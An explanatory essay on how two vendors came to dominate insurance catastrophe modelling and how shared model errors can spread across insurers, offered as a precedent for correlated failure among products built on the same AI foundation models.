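# Catastrophe model vendor concentration as a precedent for correlated foundation model failure

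## What a catastrophe model does for an insurer

A catastrophe model is software that simulates thousands of possible disasters, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, and estimates what each would cost an insurer. Property insurers use the results to set prices and to decide how much reinsurance to buy and how much capital they need. Most license the software from a vendor, and two vendors, AIR (owned by the data company Verisk) and RMS (owned by the financial information group Moody's), supply most of the market. An error in either product can therefore mislead many insurers about the same risk at the same time.

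Many firms now build their products on a few foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data that serve as the base for other software. Insurers have depended in a similar way on a few catastrophe model vendors for about thirty years, so their experience is a possible precedent. How good a precedent it is depends on what the software does and who relies on it.

### Why past claims work for cars and fail for hurricanes

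Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 drivers, each with a 5% chance of making a claim in a given year. It should expect about 5,000 claims, and if one driver's accident doesn't affect the chance of another's, the actual number will usually be within about 140 of that. Last year's claims are then a good guide to next year's, and a few years of records are enough to set a price.

An insurer on the Florida coast might receive hardly any wind claims for 15 years and then tens of thousands from a single hurricane. According to the Actuarial Standards Board's *Treatment of Catastrophe or Extreme Event Losses*, a professional standard for US actuaries, the most common way to account for such losses in the past was to compare catastrophe losses with ordinary losses over many years, then add the same proportion to the ordinary losses expected the next year. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of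 Catastrophe Model Output* (2018) says the record covered five to 25 years and that such methods are inadequate for pricing.

A storm with a 1% chance of striking each year will be missing from about 78% of all 25-year records. An insurer that sets its prices from one of those records charges nothing for the storm, while an insurer whose record includes it once charges as though it came every 25 years, four times its actual frequency.

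Old claims also describe a coast that has since changed. Builders change their materials, states change their building codes, and people move. Florida's population more than tripled between 1970 and 2022, growing by an average of 2.3% a year according to a primer on catastrophe models in *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2025), the minutes of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state regulators work together.

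Hurricane Andrew showed the value of catastrophe models in 1992. A few hours after it struck southern Florida, one vendor estimated the insured loss at $13 billion. According to the NAIC primer, insurers who worked only from past claims did not believe the figure. The final cost was $15.5 billion, and nine insurers became insolvent, by the American Academy of Actuaries' count.

### From a simulated storm to an insurance loss

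The software works in stages, each passing its results to the next. Vendors name the stages differently but put them in much the same order.

A catastrophe model starts with a catalogue of events. The vendor's scientists combine the historical record with the physics of storms or faults to generate thousands of possible disasters, each with a location, a strength and a yearly rate. Many have no historical counterpart. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013), a guide for staff in the London insurance market, notes that the vendor fixes this catalogue. The same events run every time, so two companies with the same product can compare their results event by event, but they also share whatever the catalogue leaves out.

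For each event, the software then calculates how intense the hazard is at each location. For a hurricane, this is the peak wind speed at every address in the storm's path, allowing for terrain that slows the wind. For an earthquake, it is how strongly the ground shakes, which depends partly on the soil.

The model then estimates damage using a vulnerability curve, which converts wind speed into a mean damage ratio, the average repair cost as a share of the building's value. A wooden house has a different curve from a concrete office block, and a building's age or how its roof attaches to the walls can shift the curve further. The insurer supplies these details, and the software estimates any that are missing. The Lloyd's Market Association cautions that the results show no extra uncertainty when details are estimated, even though the estimates may be poor.

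The last stage applies the terms of the policy. Suppose a house has $400,000 of cover and a 2% hurricane deductible, so the owner bears the first $8,000 of any hurricane loss. If one storm in the catalogue brings winds for which the curve gives 10% damage, the loss is $40,000 and the insurer pays $32,000. In practice the software uses a spread of possible damage around the 10%, since two identical houses on one street can suffer very different damage. It adds up the insurer's losses on every house to get the total for that storm, then repeats the calculation for every storm in the catalogue to produce a table of losses.

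Users of a catastrophe model enter their own policies and can choose some settings, such as whether to account for the jump in building costs after a disaster. The vendor's scientists develop most of the rest, which the American Academy of Actuaries says users cannot alter.

### A catalogue of five storms

Everything an insurer takes from a catastrophe model comes from that table of losses. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling*, a 2021 paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society, uses a version of the table with only five hurricanes, few enough to do the sums by hand.

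| Hurricane | Chance in a year | Loss | Chance × loss | Chance of a loss at least this large | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 | 0.3% | $15 million | $45,000 | 0.30% | 333 years |
| Category 4 | 0.6% | $8 million | $48,000 | 0.90% | 111 years |
| Category 3 | 1.1% | $5 million | $55,000 | 1.99% | 50 years |
| Category 2 | 3.0% | $3 million | $90,000 | 4.93% | 20 years |
| Category 1 | 4.0% | $1 million | $40,000 | 8.73% | 11 years |

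The average annual loss is the mean yearly loss over all simulated years. Here it is $278,000, the sum of the fourth column. In most years the insurer pays nothing, and in a very bad year it pays 54 times the average.

The fifth column gives points on the exceedance probability curve, which shows the yearly chance that losses pass each amount. To find the chance of a loss of $5 million or more, work out the chance that none of the three largest storms happens and subtract it from one:

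1 − (0.997 × 0.994 × 0.989) = 0.0199, or about 2%.

This treats the storms as independent, which is slightly inconsistent with the paper's other assumption that at most one hurricane can strike in a year. Under that assumption the chances would add, and the bottom figure would be 9.0% instead of 8.73%. The difference is too small to matter here.

A return period is one divided by that chance, so a loss of $5 million or more has a return period of about 50 years. The phrase often misleads people, because two such losses can come in consecutive years and a century can pass without one.

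Insurers care most about the far end of the curve. The 1-in-200 loss is the loss with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a year. In the table it is $8 million, because only the category 5 storm costs more and its chance is 0.3%. Another common measure, tail value at risk, averages the losses in the worst years. Over the worst 1% of years, counting only the largest storm in each, that average is about $9.8 million. The Lloyd's Market Association prefers the average because it is more stable than a single point far out on the curve, which can change a lot when it is based on few events. But the average depends entirely on the far end of the curve, where the association thinks catastrophe models will always be fairly weak.

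Suppose the vendor has underestimated the rate of category 5 hurricanes, and the true figure is 0.6%. The average annual loss rises by 16%, to $323,000, which the insurer could survive. The 1-in-200 loss rises from $8 million to $15 million. A real catalogue has thousands of events, so its curve would move more smoothly than this one. Still, the figures that determine whether an insurer survives depend heavily on the rates of the rarest storms, for which the historical record has the least evidence.

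A year can bring two disasters, so insurers keep two curves, one for the largest event in a year and one for the year's total. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) illustrates the difference with four simulated years in the format that AIR uses. Year 1 has a loss of 100, year 2 has none, year 3 has losses of 500 and 300, and year 4 has a loss of 100. The worst single event is 500, but the worst year is 800. RMS instead provides a list of events, each with a yearly rate, an average loss and a spread, and the user simulates years from it.

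### Where the numbers go

Insurers build the average annual loss into their premiums. An insurer with the five-storm catalogue has to collect $278,000 a year from its customers for hurricanes alone, before expenses and profit. The software can calculate each house's share of that figure, and some insurers use the result to decide whether the house is worth covering.

The rest of the curve helps an insurer decide how much of the risk to pass on. Reinsurers sell insurers cover for their largest losses, and brokers arrange the deals. Suppose the insurer bears the first $3 million of any hurricane loss and buys reinsurance for the next $5 million. The reinsurer would pay $5 million after a category 4 or 5 storm and $2 million after a category 3, which averages $67,000 a year. That average is the starting point for the price of the reinsurance.

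To cover losses between $8 million and $15 million, the insurer might use a $7 million catastrophe bond, whose investors lose principal if a specified disaster loss occurs. Only the category 5 storm would cause losses that high, and it would wipe out the bond, so investors face a modeled 0.3% chance each year of losing all their principal and want interest that reflects that risk. If the true chance is 0.6%, they have accepted twice the risk they thought they had. They have little besides the models to judge the risk by. The American Academy of Actuaries describes reinsurers and capital markets as relying on the model vendors' definitions as well as their output when they set terms and negotiate prices.

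Rating agencies, which grade insurers' financial strength, also want to see the curve. Homer and Li report that, as of 2017, AM Best was asking each insurer for its 100-year wind loss and its 250-year earthquake loss.

Public supervisors check whether insurers hold enough capital to pay their claims. In the United States, the capital formula includes a catastrophe risk charge based on 100-year hurricane and earthquake losses from a list of vendors' catastrophe models, according to a draft NAIC primer (2024). Regulators formally added wildfire in spring 2026, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams (2026). The European Union's Solvency II rules use the 1-in-200 loss. Bermuda, where many of the world's reinsurers are based, uses the average loss over the worst 1% of years. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025) estimates that catastrophe losses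 on that scale would consume an average of 29.5% of a large insurer's capital, even after reinsurance payouts.

So the insurer's price, the reinsurer's price, the bond's interest, the credit rating and the capital requirement can all depend on one vendor's estimate of how often a category 5 hurricane makes landfall. The Bermuda Monetary Authority concludes that if vendors underestimate losses, the whole industry's capital may suffer. Insurers add their own margin, partly to allow for errors in the catastrophe models, and in Bermuda it averaged 11.9% in 2024. A margin of that size would absorb a small error but would help little with the doubled storm rate above, which raised the 1-in-200 loss by almost 90%.

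### Correlated error and contagion

Insurers can get into trouble together for several reasons, some of which involve no mistake. If a hurricane causes losses for two insurers at once, those losses are correlated, but both insurers may have charged the right price and held enough capital.

Correlated error is the tendency of different firms or systems to be wrong in the same cases. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a joint project of the London insurer Amlin and researchers at the Oxford Martin School, cites the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as an example. Nearly everyone who dealt in mortgage-backed securities valued them with more or less the same models, because the credit rating agencies had made those models standard. When the models' assumptions about house prices failed, everyone who relied on them was wrong at the same time.

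Contagion is failure that passes from one firm to another. If a reinsurer goes bankrupt after an earthquake, an insurer that was counting on its payments may fail too, even if the insurer's own estimates were sound. Contagion and correlated error can occur together, as they did in 2008, but they call for different remedies. A supervisor can limit contagion by making an insurer spread its cover over ten reinsurers, but this does very little to reduce correlated error if all ten took their storm rates from the same catalogue.

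The same distinction applies to AI. A hospital's note-taking tool, a bank's loan software and an insurer's claims system may all use one foundation model, quite possibly a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. If that model tends to misread a certain kind of document, all three products may misread it, even though the hospital has never dealt with the bank. This is an inference from how the products are built, and researchers have to measure how often it happens. Insurance has a longer record of what happens when many firms take the same judgement from the same supplier.

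## Why two vendors supply most of the market

Three American companies that date from the 1980s came to supply most of the catastrophe models insurers license. Two of them, AIR and RMS, still dominate, but the third, EQECAT, has almost disappeared from the one public survey that tracks which vendors insurers use.

### From three vendors to two

Karen Clark developed the first hurricane catastrophe model and founded Applied Insurance Research, later called AIR, in Boston in 1987. RMS began at Stanford University a year later. EQE International, an engineering firm in Oakland, sold its own models under the name EQECAT.

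Business was slow until Hurricane Andrew. Clark told Insurance & Technology that AIR had about 30 clients before the storm. Afterwards, reinsurance prices rose sharply, and investors set up eight new reinsurers in Bermuda that specialised in property catastrophes. According to StrategicRisk, these companies used catastrophe models from the start and bought them from the same three vendors. Insurance Journal (2002) reported an estimate by the research firm TowerGroup that RMS had half the market by 1999.

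Larger companies later bought all three. Insurance Services Office, a data company that is now part of Verisk, bought AIR in 2002 (Insurance Journal, 2007). CoreLogic, a property data company now called Cotality, bought EQECAT in December 2013 (Insurance Journal, 2013). Moody's bought RMS from Daily Mail and General Trust, a British newspaper publisher, for about $2 billion in 2021 (Insurance Journal, 2021).

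None of these deals merged one vendor with another. EQECAT lost its place because insurers stopped using it. In 2011 about a quarter of the large insurers in Bermuda used its catastrophe models, always alongside a rival's. That share was 14% in 2013, the year CoreLogic bought the company, and zero by 2017. Because its Bermuda customers used EQECAT as an extra opinion, it was the easiest of the three vendors to give up.

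### The cost of building a rival

A vendor spends most of its money before it has a customer. Fatia Grandjean of RMS told Insurance Journal in 2002 that one catastrophe model commonly took six months to three years to build, and RMS then had about 50 of them. RenaissanceRe, a Bermuda reinsurer, had spent more than $20 million on its own models and employed eight to ten people full time to maintain and extend them.

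To recover $20 million in costs, an established vendor with 100 customers needs $200,000 from each, while a new vendor with five customers needs $4 million from each. The established vendor can therefore charge less or spend more on its science, and either will help it keep its customers. It also has a catalogue for most of the places where a large insurer does business. A newcomer that covers only Florida hurricanes, however well, can't meet that insurer's need to model earthquakes in Japan.

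Claims data are harder to get than money. To draw a vulnerability curve, a vendor needs to know how much damage winds of a given speed did to a given type of house, and the best evidence is what insurers paid for repairs. According to slides by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, the claims data behind all three vendors' products came from Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake of 1994. Insurers own such data and have more reason to share them with a vendor whose software they already use, which probably gives the largest vendors an advantage that a newcomer can't simply buy.

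The shortage also limits what an insurer gains from a second vendor. If both vendors fitted their damage curves to the same hurricane, the curves may share some errors. The slides describe the three vendors' catastrophe models as "similar but not equal".

### Why buyers prefer a familiar product

An insurer uses its loss estimates to negotiate with other companies. In 2002 Uday Virkud of AIR described the business as "feeding the risk transfer food chain", from the agent who sells a policy to the reinsurer that covers the largest losses. Companies at each stage used different tools built on the same catastrophe models. Most of the larger brokers rented RMS's models and ran them in their own offices.

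Each company that adopts a leading catastrophe model gives its trading partners a reason to adopt it too. Suppose an insurer wants reinsurance and its broker asks ten reinsurers to quote. If all ten know the model behind the loss estimates, they also know its biases, such as high estimates for wooden houses, and can move on to discussing the price. If the model is unfamiliar, each reinsurer must either learn how its results differ or run the policies again in software it trusts. The insurer may then get a worse price, even if the unfamiliar model is better.

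Simplitium called the market a duopoly. Its platform offers catastrophe models from many vendors, so it would gain from a more open market. It accepted that relying on a few vendors had standardised the industry's data, methods and vocabulary, but complained that insurers struggled to switch vendors and new vendors struggled to get started. Artemis, which reported the argument in *Cat risk modelling "duopoly" limits re/insurance industry view of risk*, thought "duopoly" perhaps a little harsh but agreed that many firms could not afford a second vendor.

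The licence is only part of that expense. Staff have to learn the second product and test it against the company's own claims data. When the two products give different results, someone has to decide which result to use and defend the choice to the board. Dickie Whitaker, chief executive of the open-source platform Oasis, says the cost of getting several catastrophe models approved under Solvency II has also put insurers off, but the European insurance supervisor rejects this (Cundy, *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study*). Solvency II took effect only in 2016, so it cannot explain how the vendors first came to dominate.

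Executives may also choose the market leader because that choice is easier to defend. If they lose money, they can point to competitors who did the same, while an executive who picked an obscure vendor has to explain why. This motive is plausible but hard to document, and the closest evidence is about habit. *(Re)insurance Decision-Makers Are Over-reliant, on "Autopilot," Overly Trusting of Models* (GlobeNewswire, 2015) reports that a project by Amlin and the Oxford Martin School found that decision-makers relied too heavily on models and were on "autopilot". Such decision-makers will tend to renew the licence they have, whatever their reason for first buying it.

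Some of these pressures should also apply to AI. A foundation model is expensive to build but cheap to supply to one more customer, and testing a second one takes staff time. The need for comparable figures is more specific to insurance. A hospital and a bank don't negotiate with each other over the output of their AI tools, so neither gains much from using the same foundation model as the other.

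### What insurers in Bermuda use

Each year the Bermuda Monetary Authority asks the largest commercial insurers it supervises which vendors' catastrophe models they use to add up their exposure to disasters. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) reproduces the answers for 2011 to 2017. The Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2021 Report* (2022) covers 2017 to 2021, and its latest report covers 2020 to 2024.

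The three sets can be joined because they use the same categories and give identical figures for overlapping years. According to the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk in Bermuda* (2017), insurers switched from single-company to consolidated reporting in 2016, which accounts for some of the movement that year.

| Year | AIR only | RMS only | More than one vendor | Chance that two respondents rely on the same single vendor |
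|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6.1% | 33.3% | 60.6% | 11% |
| 2014 | 16.7% | 30.6% | 52.8% | 12% |
| 2017 | 18.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% | 20% |
| 2019 | 20.9% | 32.6% | 46.5% | 15% |
| 2020 | 37.1% | 34.3% | 28.6% | 26% |
| 2021 | 37.5% | 28.1% | 34.4% | 22% |
| 2022 | 46.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 35% |
| 2023 | 42.4% | 27.3% | 30.3% | 25% |
| 2024 | 50.0% | 36.7% | 13.3% | 38% |

The last column is a calculation from the others. Pick two respondents at random. The chance that both use only AIR is the AIR-only share multiplied by itself, and the same goes for RMS. Adding the two gives:

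2020: 0.371² + 0.343² = 0.255, or about 26%

2024: 0.500² + 0.367² = 0.385, or about 38%

A single year's results are weak evidence because the samples are small. The percentages are consistent with a survey of 35 insurers in 2020 and 30 in 2024, so a few companies can change the results substantially. The number using both AIR and RMS appears to have gone from ten in 2020 to 11, five, ten and then four. In the survey data, the chance of a shared sole vendor was no higher in 2023 than in 2020.

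The change since 2011 is much larger, from 39% of respondents relying on one vendor to 87% in 2024. Whitaker, on the other side of the Atlantic, also has the impression that reliance on a single catastrophe model has become more common.

Yet the market has become less dependent on RMS. About 94% of respondents used its catastrophe models in 2011, alone or with others, but only 50% did in 2024. The percentage using AIR's models hardly changed, from 64% to 63%. As a result, the chance that two randomly chosen respondents have no vendor in common rose from about 4% to 37%.

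So model use became more diverse across the market but less diverse within firms. An error in RMS's hurricane rates would now affect fewer of Bermuda's insurers, but those affected would be less likely to notice it. Only about a quarter of RMS's users had another vendor's estimate for comparison in 2024, down from roughly two-thirds in 2011.

The survey counts companies, so a large reinsurer has the same weight as a much smaller one. It also covers only one use of the software. The Bermuda Monetary Authority says that many insurers hold licences for both AIR and RMS, and some may consult the second product when pricing a contract even if they leave it out of their totals.

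### How far insurers depart from the vendors

Insurers can also build their own catastrophe models, and 41.3% of the Bermuda respondents had done so in 2024. That share has moved between about 33% and 44% since 2012 with no clear trend, so insurers have not made up for the loss of second vendors by building more models themselves.

Most in-house catastrophe models do not seem to serve as a check on AIR or RMS. The Bermuda Monetary Authority says insurers are more likely to build one when they cover specialised risks that the vendors leave out. Vendors' models could simulate about 88% of the catastrophe exposure in Bermuda in 2024, and insurers modelled about 99% of it in some way. In-house models are most needed for the 11 percentage points in between. An insurer has less reason to build its own model for Florida hurricanes, which the vendors cover thoroughly. RenaissanceRe is an exception.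 Its financial vice president said in 2002 that every model has a bias and that the company ran as many as it could on each risk.

Insurers can disagree with a vendor more cheaply by raising the loading, the margin they add to its estimates. The average loading in Bermuda fell from 9.2% in 2012 to 5.4% in 2016, which the authority attributed partly to better data and wider vendor coverage. It then rose from 6.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024, for reasons that the authority says include higher claims costs, climate change, and smaller perils that the vendors may not fully capture.

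The rise suggests that insurers have become less willing to accept vendors' figures without adjustment. They vary the loading by region and peril, so it can express a real difference of opinion. But 57.9% of them estimate the loading rather than calculate it analytically, and every loading is applied to the vendor's figure. Suppose the true loss is $100 million and the vendor's estimate is $70 million. An insurer that adds 12% arrives at $78.4 million and a more cautious one that adds 30% arrives at $91 million, so both still underestimate the loss.

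Users can also choose between two views of how often hurricanes occur. The near-term view reflects the warm phase that the North Atlantic entered in the mid-1990s, and the long-term view averages over warm and cool phases. Two insurers with the same vendor may therefore use different hurricane rates, although about 74% of respondents used the near-term view in 2024.

### Oasis and the smaller vendors

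The most organised attempt to widen the choice came from the customers. Twenty-one insurers, reinsurers and brokers set up the Oasis Loss Modelling Framework, according to *Insurers play down ‘misuse’ threat of open source cat model framework*. Oasis is a not-for-profit platform on which anyone can build and run a catastrophe model. When it launched in early 2014, its backers told Carrier Management (2014) that it would lower costs and make models' workings easier to inspect.

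Oasis splits a catastrophe model into separate parts for hazard, vulnerability, damage and insured loss. A team of flood scientists can then concentrate on the hazard and use existing software to apply deductibles and policy limits. This removes part of the fixed cost that keeps newcomers out. At least one established vendor warned that the framework was "open to misuse".

The large vendors have since opened their own platforms to smaller rivals. In April 2014, AIR announced that its Touchstone software would carry data and catastrophe models from suppliers such as KatRisk and ERN (AIR Worldwide, *AIR’s Touchstone to Integrate Third-Party Catastrophe Data and Models*, 2014). AIR's parent, Verisk, now advertises more than 400 models from over 20 vendors (*Model Exchange*).

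In February 2026 Oasis launched its own hosted service, with products from companies such as JBA and Fathom. Industry ownership is meant to protect the service from a takeover (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Oasis launches industry-owned not-for-profit cat modelling SaaS platform*). Within two days Moody's had connected it to the platform that RMS's customers use, Reinsurance News reported.

An insurer can now try a second catastrophe model without installing new software or converting all its data. It still has to test the results and persuade its reinsurers to take them seriously, and those were among the larger obstacles. If it uses a smaller vendor's model through Verisk or Moody's, it still depends on one of the two big companies for the platform, even though the smaller vendor supplies the storm rates.

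It is unclear how many insurers have taken up the offer. The Bermuda tables have categories only for AIR, RMS and EQECAT, so a company that ran KatRisk's flood model alongside AIR's products would presumably appear as "AIR only". The figures may therefore overstate how many insurers rely on one vendor. In December 2025 the authority still described the market as concentrated on two vendors, but it based this on the same survey answers.

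## How an error in a shared model reaches many insurers

If a vendor underestimates an insurer's worst hurricane losses by 30%, and the insurer sets its capital by that estimate, the insurer's chance of failing in any year can double. Every other insurer that relied on the estimate faces the same increase. How insurers compete, choose policies and check their results can then make the error larger.

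### How far an underestimate raises the chance of failure

Suppose the largest losses follow a power law, so that each doubling of the loss divides its yearly chance by the same factor. Write L for the true 1-in-200 loss and a for the exponent of the power law. The chance that a year's loss exceeds some large amount x is then

0.005 × (x / L)^(−a).

An insurer that holds only a fraction c of L fails when the loss exceeds c × L. Putting that amount in place of x gives

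yearly chance of failure = 0.005 × c^(−a).

With a = 2, a loss twice as large is a quarter as likely. An insurer that holds 70% of the capital it needs then has a 0.005 × 0.7^(−2) = 0.0102 chance of failing, or about 1 in 98, while its managers believe the chance is 1 in 200.

| Capital held, as a share of the true 1-in-200 loss | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 180 | 1 in 162 | 1 in 146 |
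| 70% | 1 in 140 | 1 in 98 | 1 in 69 |
| 50% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 25 |

When the exponent is higher, very large losses are rarer, but the same underestimate causes more extra failures because more of the risk lies just below the 1-in-200 loss. Each failure, however, tends to leave fewer claims unpaid.

A typical loading helps only a little. With a = 2, an insurer that adds 12% to an estimate that is 30% too low still has a 1-in-123 chance of failing each year. It would need a loading of 43% to get back to 1 in 200.

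### Twenty insurers and one estimate

In a simplified example, 20 identical insurers operate on one coast, and any hurricane costs each of them the same amount. Each has a true 1-in-200 loss of $100 million and holds exactly the capital required by its vendor's estimate of that loss. Any vendor has a one-in-four chance of estimating the loss at $70 million, and otherwise gets it right.

If each of the 20 insurers uses a different vendor and the vendors' errors are unrelated, about five insurers will be short of capital. If all 20 use the same vendor, there is a three-in-four chance that none will be short and a one-in-four chance that all of them will be.

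Now a hurricane costs each insurer $85 million. On average, five of the 20 insurers fail, whether they use separate vendors or the same one. With separate vendors, the chance that more than ten fail is about 0.4%, but with one vendor there is a 25% chance that all 20 fail.

The average over all years is also the same. With a = 2, the yearly chance of a loss between $70 million and $100 million is 0.0102 − 0.0050 = 0.0052, and the expected number of failures a year is

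20 × (0.0050 + 0.25 × 0.0052) = 0.126.

The 0.0050 is for hurricanes that cost each insurer more than $100 million. These hurricanes ruin all 20 insurers even if every estimate is right, so the failures come from correlated losses rather than error.

Sharing a vendor therefore doesn't make any single insurer in this example more likely to fail, but it matters to everyone else. After five failures, the 15 solvent insurers can take over the policies and keep selling cover, but after 20 failures no insurers are left to do so. Sandberg (2015) warns in *All models are wrong, some are useful* that correlated mistakes make it much more likely that a large part of the industry fails together, and that governments may then have to pay for a bailout.

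### How many opinions the market has

Most markets lie between those two extremes, and a short formula shows where. Suppose n estimates have errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between any two of the errors. If s² is the variance of one error, the variance of their average is

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With unrelated errors it would be s² / n. The n estimates are therefore worth as much as

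n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The same 1 + (n − 1)r term appears in a derivation by the Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party (2009), a group of British actuaries who studied how errors in pricing interact with competition.

Take 20 insurers again, with half using AIR's estimate and half using RMS's, and suppose the two vendors' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The insurers add no information of their own, so n is 2:

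2 / (1 + 0.5) = 1.33.

If the two vendors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 companies together have the equivalent of one and a third independent estimates. Adding a third or fourth vendor would provide limited help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number of vendors would be equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

The 0.5 is only an illustration. To measure the real figure, researchers would need to know both vendors' errors in many large disasters, which are rare. But it is probably well above zero, because vendors draw on some of the same claims data and often rely on the same government science. RMS (2014) gave Japanese earthquakes as an example of systemic risk that arose because every modeller took its parameters from one official source. *Blind Faith* (Leonard, 2015) quotes J.B. Crozet, head of underwriting modelling at Amlin, as saying that a vendor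 who disagreed with the US Geological Survey about American earthquakes "would really struggle to sell a model".

Separate teams can also make the same mistakes without sharing any data. Amlin and the Oxford Martin School cite work from the 1980s on safety-critical software, in which several programmers independently wrote versions of the same program so that a majority vote among the versions could override an error in any one of them. The programmers tended to make errors in the same places.

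### The white paper of 2015

Insurers can make a vendor's error worse after the software leaves the vendor. The fullest account of how this happens is the white paper that Amlin and the Oxford Martin School published in November 2015. Amlin had been working with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, since early 2014, and 30 volunteers wrote the paper, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015).

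The contributors included staff from AIR, RMS, the Bank of England and the rating agency Standard & Poor's, as well as insurers and brokers. Few groups could have known more about how the industry uses the software. But they contributed under the Chatham House rule, so readers can't trace a claim to the person or company it came from. The paper also acknowledges that its members' experience leaned towards catastrophe modelling in London.

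The paper sorts the causes into faults in models, pressures on organisations and habits of the people who use the results. It aims to weigh these causes for a scorecard that companies could use to rate themselves. Data on past failures, the preferred basis for the weights, were scarce, so the paper relies on a structured poll of experts, a computer simulation and a pilot experiment with underwriters, the staff who decide which risks to accept and at what price. It is therefore better evidence that informed people worried about these causes than of how much damage each one does.

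One of the simpler faults comes from missing data. If an insurer doesn't know how a building is constructed, the software may use the average for the area. If that average is wrong for some kind of building, every insurer that left the field blank for such buildings has the same error.

The first organisational cause is what the paper calls the "outsourcing of cognition". An insurer that licenses a catastrophe model has less reason to pay for its own scientists, and a vendor with few rivals can gain more authority than its work deserves. Vendors also need sales, so they put most effort into the regions and perils that most customers ask about. A serious risk that matters to only a few insurers may go without a good model for years.

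### Winning the business that the software underprices

Suppose a vendor's estimates are right on average, but 30% too low for wooden houses and 30% too high for brick ones. Expected claims are $1,000 a year for either type. Ignoring expenses and profit, insurers that use the vendor's model charge $700 for a wooden house and $1,300 for a brick one, while rivals with better estimates charge about $1,000 for both. Owners of wooden houses therefore buy from the insurers that use the model, and owners of brick houses buy from the rivals. The insurers that use the model then collect only $700 for every $1,000 of expected claims, even though its errors cancel out across all houses.

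The bidder who wins is often the one who made the biggest mistake, which economists call the winner's curse. The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party simulated up to ten insurers competing for 10,000 identical risks, each with a true claims cost of 70. Every insurer aimed to charge 100 but made unbiased random errors with a standard deviation of 10, and customers always took the lowest quote. With one insurer, claims were 70% of premiums. With two, the average winning quote fell to 94.4 and claims rose to 74.2% of premiums. With ten, the average winning quote was 84.6 and claims were 82.8% of premiums.

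The actuaries then took real household insurance quotes from insurers' websites and calculated what would happen if customers always bought the cheapest. The ratio of claims to premiums rose from 60% with one insurer to 97% with 39. In practice, some people stay with a familiar company. Household insurance is also much more price-driven than reinsurance, where a buyer often needs several companies to share a contract. In another of the working party's simulations, a buyer needed three insurers and so paid the third-lowest quote, which reduced the effect.

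Sharing a vendor weakens this kind of selection. In the working party's formula, competition lowers the average winning quote by an amount proportional to √(1 − r), where r is now the correlation between insurers' estimates. With ten insurers whose errors are unrelated, competition lowers the average winning quote from 100 by about 15.4. At a correlation of 0.75 the reduction is 7.7, and with identical estimates it is zero, because no insurer undercuts another by mistake. However, any error they all share remains in the price, and they cannot discover it from a competitor's higher quote.

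The same simulations suggest why an insurer might prefer to follow the market. A company whose pricing errors were twice as large as its rivals' won more business but had worse results on it. A company with errors half as large had better results but lost much of its market share to rivals who underpriced. The working party concluded that an insurer with an unusual but weak model does worse than one that follows the market. Building an independent view is therefore risky unless that view is good, which is hard to establish for hurricanes.

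Insurers can also select against themselves when they try to improve their portfolios. If the market price for both the wooden and the brick houses is $1,200, the software shows a profit of $500 on each wooden house and a loss of $100 on each brick one, when the true profit is $200 on both. An insurer that follows these estimates keeps the wooden houses and drops the brick ones. This can happen without a better-informed rival, and every insurer using the same software has reason to make the same choice. If the 30% error extends to the largest losses, these insurers hold only 70% of the capital they need, even though the vendor's average error was zero.

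The white paper says that competition can favour portfolios fitted to the models, but it gives no data on how many insurers hold such portfolios. It also warns that insurers may become more alike as each spreads its risks in the same way. Robert May and colleagues found that this had happened among banks before the 2008 crisis, but the white paper does not establish how far it happens in insurance.

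Underpricing is harder to correct when losses are rare. A car insurer that charges too little sees the claims within months, but one that underprices hurricane risk may look well run for a decade. Competitors that refuse to match its prices lose customers in the meantime, and the white paper describes the result as a "race to the bottom".

### Choosing a favourable result

PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that insurers often averaged the results from several vendors, then chose the figure that best suited their purpose, such as buying reinsurance, satisfying a rating agency or persuading a regulator to allow higher prices. Insurers in Florida can have many models to choose from. *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2025) used loss estimates from seven hurricane models that regulators had approved for property insurance there.

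This practice, known as model shopping, is better documented than most of the causes the white paper lists. JLC's *Insurance Industry Relies on Flawed Models to Set Rates* describes a Herald-Tribune investigation that found insurers choosing models, or ways of using them, that raised their profits. Several had asked Florida regulators for higher rates after leaving out details that reduce the estimated loss, such as roof shape.

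Those insurers wanted high estimates, so model shopping doesn't always lead to too little capital. An insurer gains from a high estimate when it asks a regulator for a price increase and from a low one when it buys reinsurance or calculates its capital. Rick Thomas of the broker Acrisure Re argues in Insurance Day's *Are catastrophe models broken?* that the pressure is mostly downwards. By Thomas's account, five of the six kinds of market participant benefit from low estimates in most years, because most years bring no great disaster. After a disaster, companies can blame the models, and the market overestimates the risk for a while. Thomas infers this from incentives and doesn't measure the bias.

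If two vendors' estimates are unbiased, with unrelated errors that have a standard deviation of 10%, an insurer that always uses the lower estimate will be 5.6% too low on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will be 4% too low on average. A second vendor can therefore make an insurer's estimate worse, unless the insurer decides how to combine the two results before it sees them.

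### Errors that nobody looks for

Staff have limited time to check results and tend to spend it on the ones that surprise them. Suppose an insurer has 100 contracts of equal size and the loss estimates for 20 of them are wrong. Ten overstate the loss by 20% and ten understate it by 20%, so the total is correct. Because high figures alarm staff, they find and fix eight of the overstatements but only two of the understatements. The insurer now has half as many mistakes, but its total is 1.2% too low.

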